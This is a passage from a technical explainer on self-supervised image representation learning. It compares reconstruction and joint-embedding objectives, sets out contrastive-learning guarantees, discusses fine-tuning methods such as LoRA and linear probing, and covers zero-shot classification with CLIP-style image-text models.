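Reconstruction does better when the irrelevant features are weak. Suppose lighting has a variance of only 0.01 and shape is the same as before. Lighting then scores just 0.1 under reconstruction, so reconstruction keeps shape even if the augmentations don't change the lighting. Joint embedding would keep lighting if the augmentations didn't change it, because a component on which two views agree perfectly gets the maximum score of 1, however small it is. Joint embedding discards lighting only when the augmentation variance is above 0.001.

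With a single useful component, reconstruction and joint embedding need equally strong augmentation when the irrelevant component has the same variance as the useful one. Reconstruction needs less when the irrelevant component has lower variance, and joint embedding needs less when it has higher variance. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when irrelevant features are weak and little is known about which augmentations would help. They recommend joint embedding when irrelevant features are strong, as they usually are in real data, or when good augmentations are available. They suggest cross-validation as one way to find good augmentations, which means trying several and testing the results on held-out data. If that test measures classification, labels influence the otherwise self-supervised pre-training.

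Masking is also an augmentation, and it can help reconstruction learn features that are useful for classification. In Balestriero and LeCun's linear analysis, hiding patches brought the features for reconstruction closer to those for classification on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. On images of handwritten Arabic digits, where the two sets of features were already close, masking did harm unless it hid single pixels. The best patch size varied between datasets, so a developer without labels would have trouble choosing it.

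### A test on corrupted photographs

Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks, using 100 ImageNet categories and three kinds of image corruption at increasing severity. They compared MAE with DINO and BYOL, another self-distillation method. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent at the mildest and most severe levels.

| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
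|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9 to 46.8 | 61.6 to 44.8 | 64.1 to 51.3 | 25.1 |
| DINO | 68.7 to 60.2 | 67.6 to 59.0 | 69.4 to 64.9 | 10.5 |
| BYOL | 66.7 to 58.7 | 67.2 to 56.4 | 70.1 to 63.8 | 12.4 |

MAE lost about twice as much of its accuracy as the joint-embedding methods. The comparison with DINO is more informative than the one with BYOL, because MAE and DINO both used vision transformers while BYOL used a ResNet.

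These results fit the theory but do not test it closely. In the linear model, corruption adds irrelevant variation without changing the useful components, but pixelation and blur also destroy detail that could help identify an object. MAE's larger drop could be partly because it depends more on that detail.

### Where the linear model falls short

The linear analysis assumes that useful and irrelevant features lie in separate directions and that the augmentations act along the same directions. Photographs don't fit these assumptions neatly. Masking also blanks out whole groups of neighbouring pixels at once, so the two simple scores don't describe MAE's training exactly.

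The example also assumed that the encoder had too little room to keep everything, but MAE's encoder has enough. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours contains 768 values, and the ViT-Base encoder outputs 768 numbers for each patch, so it isn't forced to discard lighting or shape. Balestriero and LeCun expect a large enough autoencoder to eventually learn the useful features. They proved that, for a high-capacity encoder, the linear analysis is correct at the start of training but stays correct throughout only if the decoder is linear, which MAE's is not.

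For a model like MAE, the variance argument therefore better explains which features are learned first than which are missing at the end. This is consistent with the finding by He et al. that training only the last few blocks recovers most of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. If pre-training had erased the useful information, training so few blocks could not have restored it.

*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) uses a synthetic experiment to show how useful information can be present but hard to pick out. The experiment mixed a hidden signal with noise in 20 measured values and compressed them to four numbers. A model that predicted its own representations recovered the signal better than a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction. PCA's first four components did about as well as the autoencoder, but its next four beat both models and held up better under heavy noise.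 PCA had separated the signal from the noise almost perfectly but gave no indication of which components held the signal, which a few labelled examples could reveal.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

The problem with MAE's objective is that it predicts pixels, not that it hides part of the image. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) keep the masking but predict representations, as V-JEPA 2 does for video. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) reports that I-JEPA, the image version, beat reconstruction-based models on linear probes. It did so without the hand-designed crops and colour changes that most joint-embedding methods need.

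Their paper gives the example of a street scene with pavement, a parked car and open sky. The hidden region might contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. A model trained on squared pixel error does best by predicting the average of the possibilities, which is a blur that looks like none of them. Squared pixel error also penalizes every error in texture, a detail that a representation can leave out.

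An ordinary JEPA still makes a single prediction, so it too averages over the possible contents. Giakoumoglou and colleagues added a random variable that lets the model produce several predictions. With the same architecture and training schedule, their version classified images better than I-JEPA, although each of the main results comes from one training run.

### What contrastive learning can guarantee

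Theorists have also tried to prove that contrastive training leads to good classification. *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (Ji, Deng and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for linear models, contrastive training beats autoencoders both at recovering the underlying features and on later tasks. Other researchers have derived bounds that also apply to deep networks, but these require assumptions about the data.

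Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assumed that unlabelled data come from hidden classes, such as "dog" or "tree". Each matching pair consists of two independent draws from one class, and the later task uses those same classes. For telling two classes apart, with one non-match per pair in training, they proved that

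$$L_{\text{classify}} \le \frac{L_{\text{contrast}} - \tau}{1 - \tau} + \text{an error that shrinks with more data}$$

Here $L_{\text{classify}}$ is the average loss of a classifier that compares an input with the mean features of each class, and $\tau$ is the chance that two random inputs belong to the same class. For 100 equally common classes, $\tau$ is 0.01.

Contrastive training compares an input with a random example from its own class and a random "non-match". The proof uses the fact that replacing these examples with the averages of their classes can only lower the loss, and comparing an input with class averages is already a way to classify it. The term $\tau$ accounts for non-matches that happen to come from the input's own class, which training wrongly pushes away from it.

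Arora and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-100, using the labels to create pairs that met their assumption. A classifier based on class averages distinguished two classes 92.0 per cent of the time with the contrastive features and 95.9 per cent with features from supervised training. The gap was much larger when choosing among all 100 classes, a task the theorem does not cover. A trained linear classifier on the contrastive features reached 36.9 per cent, while class averages on the supervised features reached 69.9 per cent.

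In practice, matching pairs are not independent draws from a class, since two crops of one photograph show the same dog in the same light. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) replaces the independence assumption with one about how augmented images connect. Its theory uses a graph of every possible augmented image, with a link between any two that could come from the same original. Photos of two very different French bulldogs may share no augmented view, but a chain of photos of intermediate bulldogs can connect them. Links between photos of dogs and cats are extremely rare.

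HaoChen and colleagues showed that a version of the contrastive loss finds the clusters in this graph. They bounded the error of the best linear probe by

$$\text{probe error} \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate of a classifier that has to name the class from an augmented image alone. The quantity $\rho$ measures how well connected each cluster is. Any attempt to divide the graph into more pieces than it has clusters must cut at least a fraction $\rho$ of the links of some piece. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, so the formula does not give an actual percentage. Halving $\rho$ makes the bound four times larger.

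The theorem also requires an encoder that is flexible enough to minimise the loss and has more than twice as many outputs as clusters. The clusters don't have to match the classes one to one. Each breed of dog could form its own cluster, and a linear probe could still combine them into "dog". The number of labelled examples needs to grow only in proportion to the number of outputs.

### Choosing augmentations

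Good augmentations connect images within a class without connecting different classes. If they are too weak, few images share a view and $\rho$ is close to zero. If they are too strong, the class may no longer be recognisable from the altered image, and $\alpha$ rises. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of cars and pens. Close crops of two different cars may both show a tyre, which links the cars, but a crop of a pen will rarely look like either.

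The right choice of augmentations also depends on the task. Training with random colour changes helps an encoder recognise a tomato under different lighting, but it removes the information needed to tell a ripe tomato from a green one.

An encoder can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss and still have this problem. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which matching views have identical features and the features are spread evenly overall, as contrastive training intends, yet classification is no better than guessing. This can happen when no two images share a view, because the encoder can then assign each image its own arbitrary position, with dogs and cats mixed together.

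The network's architecture can matter as much as the loss. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows this with strings of +1s and −1s. The first few values determined which of two classes a string belonged to. Augmentation shrank the other values, which didn't affect the class, by a random factor. It left their signs intact, so an encoder could still recover the whole string, and no two strings had an augmented version in common.

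| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to succeed | 4.939 | 100 |
| Constructed to fail | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The two constructed encoders have the same loss, but one classifies perfectly and the other does no better than chance. Among the trained encoders, the linear one had the worst loss and by far the best accuracy, because it was too simple to use the signs. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, added 15 points to the two-layer network's accuracy with almost no change in its loss.

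Saunshi and colleagues proved that when augmented versions of different inputs never overlap, no useful guarantee of accuracy can ignore the architecture and training method. In experiments on real images and text, they found that networks with similar contrastive losses differed greatly in accuracy.

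## What does fine-tuning change, and how much of it is needed?

The amount of fine-tuning can be measured in labelled examples, trained weights or computation, and one of these can be tiny while the others are large. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) improved the maths of a language model with 7.6 billion weights by training just 13 numbers. The training still used 7,500 problems with known answers, and the model generated 90,000 solutions.

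### Labels, weights and computation

Pre-training can reduce the number of labels needed for fine-tuning without reducing the number of weights trained. Bridge, Sun and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning*, 2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer with 4.8 million weights to outline pets in photographs. After masked pre-training on 200,000 unlabelled images, 250 labelled photographs were enough for an overlap score of 57.1 out of 100. Without pre-training, the same network needed 2,000 labelled photographs to reach 56.9. The benefit of pre-training shrank from 13.4 points with 250 labelled photographs to 3.7 with 6,000.

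LoRA reduces the number of trained weights instead, since it trains only the correction $BA$ to a frozen matrix $W_0$. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, the correction has

$$8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$$

trained weights, or 0.39 per cent as many. The product $BA$ is still a full 4096 × 4096 matrix, so adding it can change every entry of $W_0$. LoRA limits the directions in which the weights can move, not how many of them move.

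The saving in computation is much smaller. For an $N \times N$ matrix, full fine-tuning takes about $3N^2$ multiplications per input vector: $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the error back to earlier layers and $N^2$ to work out the matrix's own update. LoRA replaces the last step with about $6Nr$ multiplications, where $r$ is the rank. With $N = 4096$ and $r = 8$,

$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} \approx 0.67$$

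so training 256 times fewer weights saves only a third of the arithmetic.

### What labels change inside a masked autoencoder

In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) studied how full fine-tuning changes MAE's ViT-Base encoder. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment, a measure that is high when two layers place the same pairs of images close together, even if their individual features differ.

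Before fine-tuning, MAE's layers had little in common with those of MoCo v3 and DINO, two joint-embedding models with the same architecture and training images. The attention layers and the normalisation layers, which rescale features, differed most. After fine-tuning, MAE closely resembled a MoCo v3 that had only been pre-trained, and these layers had become the most similar. Joint-embedding training had produced much of the organisation that MAE gained from fine-tuning, without using labels.

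Fine-tuning moved information about categories to the end of the encoder. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on a masked autoencoder (MAE) scored 67.7 per cent on ImageNet using the last block and 70.1 per cent using all twelve. After fine-tuning, including the earlier blocks didn't improve the score. Fine-tuning also removed information about which way an object faces, which rarely matters for naming it. When Shekhar and colleagues trained an image generator to recreate photographs from the original MAE's features, the objects faced the same way as in the photographs. With the fine-tuned features, they could face either way.

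However, moving information between blocks explains only a small part of the improvement. Probing all twelve blocks recovers 2.4 of the roughly 16 points by which full fine-tuning beats a linear probe. The rest may come from information a linear probe can't use, or from distinctions the encoder learned only from the labels.

The new organisation suits classification in particular. With both encoders frozen, MAE was slightly better than MoCo v3 at detecting objects in COCO photographs, scoring 30.3 against 28.8. Training on labels for the wrong task can also make results worse. When Bridge and colleagues added a round of training on scene categories before the pet task, the outlines got worse in every configuration.

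### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few numbers fine-tuning needs to adjust. They wrote the model's weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the pre-trained weights, $z$ is a short list of $d$ trained numbers and $P$ is a fixed random projection that spreads them across the whole network. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90 per cent of the score from full fine-tuning.

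For RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT with 355 million weights, training 207 numbers was enough to reach 90 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy at judging whether two sentences were paraphrases. The older and smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the 90 per cent threshold includes the accuracy that guessing would achieve. If full fine-tuning reaches 85 per cent accuracy on a task with two equally common answers, the threshold is 76.5 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so meeting the threshold requires only about three-quarters of the improvement that full fine-tuning achieves.

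Pre-training lowers the intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six language tasks every 10,000 updates. The intrinsic dimension kept falling, although pre-training never used the labels for those tasks. Larger models also tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension, but that comparison covered existing models with different training methods.

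### When low-rank updates are enough

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) applied the same idea to individual matrices, training 4.7 million weights in GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The adapted model scored 91.7 per cent on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 89.5 per cent for full fine-tuning. At turning questions into database queries, it scored 73.4 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent for full fine-tuning. GPT-3 still benefited greatly from training. With six examples in its input and no weight changes, it scored only 40.6 per cent on MNLI, which has three possible answers.

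Hu and colleagues also compared the update with the original weights in one attention matrix halfway through GPT-3. The update mostly strengthened directions that were already present but weak. At rank 4, the original matrix had a size of 0.32 in the update's directions, compared with 0.02 in random directions, while the update itself had a size of 6.91.

Later work found that whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data and the kind of training. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen language models. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if it adapted every layer. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the added weights could store, and sometimes when training used large batches of examples.

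In reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, even rank-1 LoRA was enough. Marking an answer right or wrong provides at most about one bit of information. In one maths experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 answers each gave at most 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA had 3 million trained weights. Supervised training can provide about a bit for every token of the correct answer, so it may need far more trained weights.

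Other supervised results are less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites an average shortfall of 1.96 points across more than 100 tasks on T5-base, a small language model. It also cites experiments with Llama-2-7B on code and maths, where LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pre-training. The gap may not be due only to training too few weights. *LoFT* (Tastan et al.) narrowed it by making the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, behave more as it does in full fine-tuning.

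There is less evidence for images. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found no clear difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on a ViT-Large, even when the number of weights LoRA trained was only 0.26 per cent of the number in the encoder. But each method had only three runs. Full fine-tuning scored 0.018 higher than the highest-rank LoRA on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty of 0.060, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

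LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA also keeps a model's word predictions closer to those it made before instruction tuning.

### Thirteen trained numbers

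Morris and colleagues made the update even smaller by sharing one short list of trained numbers across all the adapted matrices. Fixed random matrices turn this list into a different update for each adapted matrix. The team tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned.

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
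|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Some of the improvement may come from adapting to the test's format, because the same model scores 88.2 per cent before fine-tuning in figures that Morris and colleagues took from another study. But scores on harder problems also rose. After training on difficult maths problems, the average over six tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent when 13 numbers were trained, and to 55.2 per cent with full fine-tuning.

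Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Thinking Machines used a Llama base model in its main maths experiments to reduce this risk.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Training more weights can make a model worse on unfamiliar data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the new prediction head, which usually starts with random weights. Its first predictions are poor, so large errors pass back into the encoder, which starts adapting to a head that has not yet learned the task.

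In a linear model, fine-tuning affects only directions that occur in the training data. Suppose an encoder computes $h = x_1 + x_2$ and the correct answer is $2h$, but $x_2$ is zero in every training example. A linear probe learns to multiply $h$ by 2, which is correct for all inputs.

Full fine-tuning can change the encoder as well as the head. If the head starts at zero and both parts learn at the same rate in very small steps, the encoder ends up computing $1.6x_1 + x_2$ and the head multiplies this by 1.25. The model is still correct on familiar inputs, where $x_2$ is zero, but for $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ it predicts 1.25 instead of 2. This happens because training adjusted the head and the encoder's weight on $x_1$ together but left the encoder's weight on $x_2$ unchanged.

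The distortion occurs even with tiny steps, so large early updates are not its only cause. The remedy is to train a linear probe first, then fine-tune the whole model with the head starting from the probe's weights. In the example, the head would start at 2, leaving no error to change the encoder.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with image models pre-trained by contrastive learning, including CLIP. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six test sets that resemble the fine-tuning data and ten that differ from it, such as photographs for a model fine-tuned on sketches.

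| Method | Familiar data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Stopping fine-tuning early did not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the best stopping point using the changed data, full fine-tuning reached 61.3 per cent, compared with 67.1 per cent for the linear probe. But fine-tuning beat probing when the new images closely resembled the training images, or when the pre-trained features were poor.

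The linear theory exaggerates one part of the effect by predicting that features in directions absent from the training data do not move at all. In a real network trained to recognise animals, features moved almost as much for unfamiliar images (0.0167 on average) as for familiar ones (0.0188). Starting from a trained probe reduced both movements by more than 90%.

### Supervised pre-training for molecules

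Later work on molecules shows that a linear probe is not always the safer choice. *RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of fine-tuning six pre-trained models, three self-supervised and three supervised. For the self-supervised models, linear probing was consistently the worst method, even on unfamiliar kinds of molecules. Probing followed by full fine-tuning also ranked near the bottom when only 50 or 100 labelled molecules were available. Liu and colleagues conclude that the self-supervised features were not informative enough. This fits Kumar and colleagues' theory, which requires the features to be good to begin with.

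With few labels, supervised pre-training generally gave better results than self-supervised pre-training, even when its tasks differed from the new one. With all the labels, it helped only when the tasks were closely related. The table shows the prediction error of one model of each kind, trained on all the available labels and tested on molecules with unfamiliar core structures.

| Property | Pre-training | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
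|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | Self-supervised | 1.61 | 1.13 |
| Solubility in water | Supervised | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Solar-cell efficiency | Self-supervised | 2.01 | 1.38 |
| Solar-cell efficiency | Supervised | 1.83 | 1.42 |

For solubility, the supervised model with a frozen encoder was more accurate than the fully fine-tuned self-supervised model. The supervised model's pre-training had included a related solubility task but no task related to solar cells, for which both models needed substantial fine-tuning. The two models also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labels.

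### Was the ability already there?

An update of thirteen 16-bit numbers takes up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too small to contain methods for solving maths problems, so the model must have learned nearly everything it needed beforehand. Reinforcement learning also depends on the model already getting some answers right because, as Thinking Machines notes, a model that never earns a reward learns nothing. Qwen could already solve most of the GSM8K problems, and training made it more reliable.

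When a small supervised update works, it is harder to tell whether the model already had the ability. If training only 200 parameters enabled a brain-signal encoder to name sleep stages, most of the useful information would have come from pre-training. But the encoder could not have named the stages before the update, because the labels linked its features to the names. A small update might also combine steps the model could already perform into a procedure it had never carried out. For the same reasons, success after training on a few labels or a small set of instructions doesn't settle whether the ability was already there.

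The placement of the trained weights also matters. Adding fewer than a thousand weights in the right place can make a large difference, as MAE's results on bird species showed.

A large update does not show that an ability was missing, because full fine-tuning can move every weight even when a much smaller change would do. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites evidence that full fine-tuning updates have 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA correction. The distance that weights move is therefore a poor measure of how much a model, such as a brain-signal model, had to learn.

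Cases where a small update fails but full fine-tuning succeeds are more informative. Hu and colleagues expected this for a language absent from pre-training, because the model would have to learn so much new material. The remaining gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in continued pre-training on code and maths may have the same cause, although difficulties in optimising LoRA could also contribute.

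## What does a good encoder still lack for zero-shot use?

An encoder whose features separate every category in a dataset still cannot classify images on its own. Classification also requires a defined task, such as identifying the species in a photograph, and names for the possible answers. A linear probe gets both from its labelled examples. Zero-shot use has no such examples, so it needs another way to connect a description of the task to the encoder's features. For images, this is usually training on photographs paired with text.

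### Ten clusters, 3,628,800 ways to name them

Suppose an encoder turns animal photographs into vectors that form ten perfectly separate clusters, one per species. A user who has the ten names but no labelled photographs can assign them to the clusters in

$$10! = 10 \times 9 \times \dots \times 1 = 3{,}628{,}800$$

ways, and only one is correct. Tighter clusters would not help. Nine labelled photographs, each of a different species, would settle the matter.

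The encoder also doesn't specify which task the user wants done. A user could sort the same photographs by species, by the animal's colour or by location, and the encoder's output for each photograph would be the same in all three cases. Better features can make this problem worse, because they capture more properties that a user could sort by.

### How CLIP connects images to words

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors of the same length. Each training step uses 32,768 images with their captions. The contrastive loss treats each image and its own caption as a match, and the more than one billion other image-caption pairings as non-matches.

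To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each text into a vector $v_k$. CLIP compares these with the image vector $u$, multiplies the similarities by a learned scale $s$, which training caps at 100, and converts the results to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s \cos(u, v_k))}{\sum_j \exp(s \cos(u, v_j))}$$

For example, with three labels and a scale of 100:

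| Label | Cosine similarity | After scaling | Probability (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.28 | 28 | 99.7 |
| Wolf | 0.22 | 22 | 0.25 |
| Cat | 0.20 | 20 | 0.03 |

With a scale of 1, "dog" would still win, but with a probability of only 35 per cent.

The text vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier, as in a linear probe, but they come from words instead of labelled images. CLIP classified 76.2 per cent of ImageNet correctly this way, compared with 11.5 per cent for an earlier attempt to classify ImageNet from category names. Radford and colleagues found that a probe on CLIP's own features needed 16 labelled images per ImageNet category to do as well. They suggest that a word specifies the concept directly, while a few examples leave it ambiguous, because a photograph labelled "dog" may also show grass and a collar.

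On most datasets, however, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points below that of a probe trained on all the labels. The features contained distinctions that the classifier built from text did not use.

Zero-shot accuracy also depends on how the categories are worded. ImageNet has two categories called "crane", the bird and the machine, and a text encoder given only the word can't tell which one the user means. Writing "A photo of a" before each name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the vectors of 80 such phrases added another 3.5. Two of the test datasets, one of flowers and one of German traffic signs, identified their categories only by number, so zero-shot use was impossible until someone supplied the names.

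SigLIP, a later model from Google, keeps the two encoders but changes the loss. CLIP has to pick the right caption from the whole batch, while SigLIP decides separately whether each image and text belong together:

$$L = -\sum_{i,j} \log \sigma\big(y_{ij}\,(s \cos(u_i, v_j) + b)\big)$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ converts a score to a probability. In a comparison by *IronViT* (2026), SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, and PEcore had the highest average zero-shot accuracy. The paper links this to their direct training on images with text.

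### Do captions count as labels?

Some researchers call caption training self-supervised because people wrote the captions for their own purposes, no annotator chose from a list of categories, and the training method treats the caption as a second view of the image. Others call it supervised because a caption like "my beagle at the beach" adds a name that the pixels usually lack. Radford and colleagues call it "natural language supervision".

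For zero-shot naming, what the captions say matters more than where they came from. A million photographs with "dog" in the caption provide much the same information as a million noisy labels. OpenAI also influenced which names CLIP could learn when it collected image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 words and phrases, with at most 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP's success therefore doesn't show that training on images alone can produce a zero-shot classifier.

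### Attaching text to a frozen encoder

The image encoder can learn without text and be connected to words afterwards. *LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) froze a trained image encoder and trained only a text encoder to match its vectors. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to DINOv2 to produce dino.txt.

| System | Image encoder | Image-text pairs collected | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy (per cent) |
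|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Trained with the text encoder | 400 million | 76.2 |
| LiT, largest | Frozen, trained on labels | 4 billion | 85.2 |
| LiT, small test | Frozen DINO | 15 million | 55.5 |
| dino.txt | Frozen DINOv2 | 2.3 billion | 81.4 |

Siméoni later used the dino.txt recipe with a distilled DINOv3 and reached 82.3 per cent.

The small LiT test also shows that the image encoder doesn't need labels. An encoder of the same size trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, a larger and broader set of photographs, scored 55.9 per cent, almost the same as DINO. An encoder trained on ImageNet's own labels scored 64.3 per cent, but it had learned the categories in the test and was worse than DINO at matching photographs with captions.

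The quality of the frozen features matters. Jose and colleagues attached text to several encoders using the same pairs and number of training steps. MAE reached 52.3 per cent, I-JEPA 67.7, DINO 71.3 and DINOv2 78.8, while a CLIP model trained from scratch reached 73.0. The encoders differ in size and training data, but DINO's encoder was much smaller than MAE's and still did better. Features that suit a linear probe seem to suit a text encoder too, which makes sense because both classify with a single vector per category.

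Freezing the image encoder often works better than training it further. On their set of 4 billion pairs, Zhai and colleagues reached 70.1 per cent with a frozen encoder, 57.2 when they trained the same encoder further and 50.6 when they trained everything from scratch. The unfrozen encoder fitted the training captions better but did worse on other datasets, much like the distortion Kumar and colleagues found in fine-tuning.

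A frozen encoder is limiting when the text describes more than the main object. An early version of dino.txt found the right COCO photograph for a caption 35.1 per cent of the time. Adding two trainable layers on top of the frozen encoder raised this to 42.1 per cent but didn't improve ImageNet accuracy. The final version reached about 45 per cent, compared with 52.7 per cent for SigLIP.

Outlining objects from their names is harder still. On ADE20K, dino.txt had an overlap score of 20.6. When Jose and colleagues supplied the correct outlines and the model only had to name each region, the score was still 38.9. Part of the problem was the dataset's vocabulary. Captions rarely contain "person" but often contain "people", and replacing the dataset's class names with words closer to the image features added up to 2.1 points.

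### Names without pairs

The count of 3,628,800 assumes that the clusters are interchangeable, but real categories are related in ways that hint at their names. An image encoder places photographs of dogs closer to photographs of wolves than to those of trucks, and a text encoder arranges the words in a similar way. We can therefore match the two arrangements without knowing which caption belongs to which image.

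In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this with frozen encoders. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which images and texts match and rotating one set of vectors to fit those matches. With one image encoder and one text encoder, it failed in 68 of 105 trials. When they pooled the features of seven image encoder set-ups and three text encoders before running it, all 105 trials succeeded, and average zero-shot accuracy on ten datasets rose from 10.9 to 19.6 per cent.

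That is well above chance, but four answers in five are still wrong. Matching may also be harder elsewhere, because the images and captions in this test covered the same kinds of everyday scene. They came from separate halves of COCO, so no image had its own caption in the text set. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) also does without image-text pairs, but it relies on labels. It matches the weights that a trained classifier has learned for each named category to the category's name.

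Images can also contain words, such as those on signs and packaging. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) measured how an encoder's output changed when words were written on photographs. In the two largest DINOv3 models, a country's capital was among the ten words nearest to the country's name 60 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a small CLIP model and zero for the largest DINOv2. For synonyms the figure was only 6 to 10 per cent. The vectors for written words also pointed in similar directions to the vectors for photographs of the objects they name. Large image-only encoders can therefore learn some names, but a user would have to draw the category names as pictures to use them.

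### What must hold between images, captions and labels

A classifier like CLIP reaches the label indirectly. Pre-training connects images to captions, and the user's prompts connect captions to labels. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, compare this route with the best possible predictor trained directly on labelled images. For an image $X$, caption $Z$ and label $Y$, and a task with a yes-or-no answer, the two predictors are

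$$\text{direct: } P(Y=1 \mid X) \qquad \text{indirect: } E\big[\,g(Z) \mid X\,\big]$$

where $g(z)$ is the probability, according to the prompts, that caption $z$ belongs to the category. They prove that the squared difference between the direct predictor and a trained zero-shot model is at most a constant times

$$\text{residual dependence} + \text{prompt bias} + \text{estimation error}$$

Residual dependence measures what an image reveals about the label beyond what its caption reveals. It is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$. Suppose half of a set of dog photographs show beagles and half show bulldogs, but every caption says only "dog". The direct predictor can tell the breeds apart perfectly, while the indirect one gives each breed a probability of 0.5, however good the image encoder is. If a random half of the captions name the breed, the indirect predictor gives a beagle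 photograph a probability of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

of showing a beagle. That is enough to choose the right breed, so captions don't have to mention a distinction every time.

Arora and colleagues' theory of contrastive learning required the two views of an input to be independent once the class was known. Zero-shot prediction instead requires the caption to contain whatever the image shows about the class. The zero-shot theorem also assumes that images in the new task would get the same kinds of caption as similar images did in pre-training.

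Prompt bias measures how far the user's prompts differ from the captions that actually accompany images in each category. To reduce it, Mehta and Harchaoui replaced the 18 standard templates with real captions of ImageNet photographs. About ten captions per category beat the templates, and around 100 raised one model's accuracy by almost 15 points. The experiment shows how much wording can matter, but it was not strictly zero-shot because choosing the captions required labels.

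Prompts written by a language model avoid that problem, but their results are mixed. With these prompts, the model's top guesses included the right texture nearly 20 percentage points more often. For flowers, the single template "a photo of a …, a type of flower" often did better than the generated prompts.

Estimation error comes from having a limited number of image-text pairs and prompts, and it shrinks as either number grows. More pairs cannot remove the other two errors. For example, if captions never distinguish two breeds, more captions of the same kind won't help.

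### The task as an input

Captions are only one way to state a task. McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, define the general ability as a procedure

$$P: (x, t) \mapsto \text{a probability distribution over answers}$$

that accepts any input $x$ and any task $t$ from a specified set, without further training. An image encoder alone doesn't meet this definition because it has no place for $t$. The definition sets no standard of accuracy, and a model with a fixed list of ten outputs meets it for those ten tasks. A claim that a model can do "any task" therefore means little without the set of tasks.

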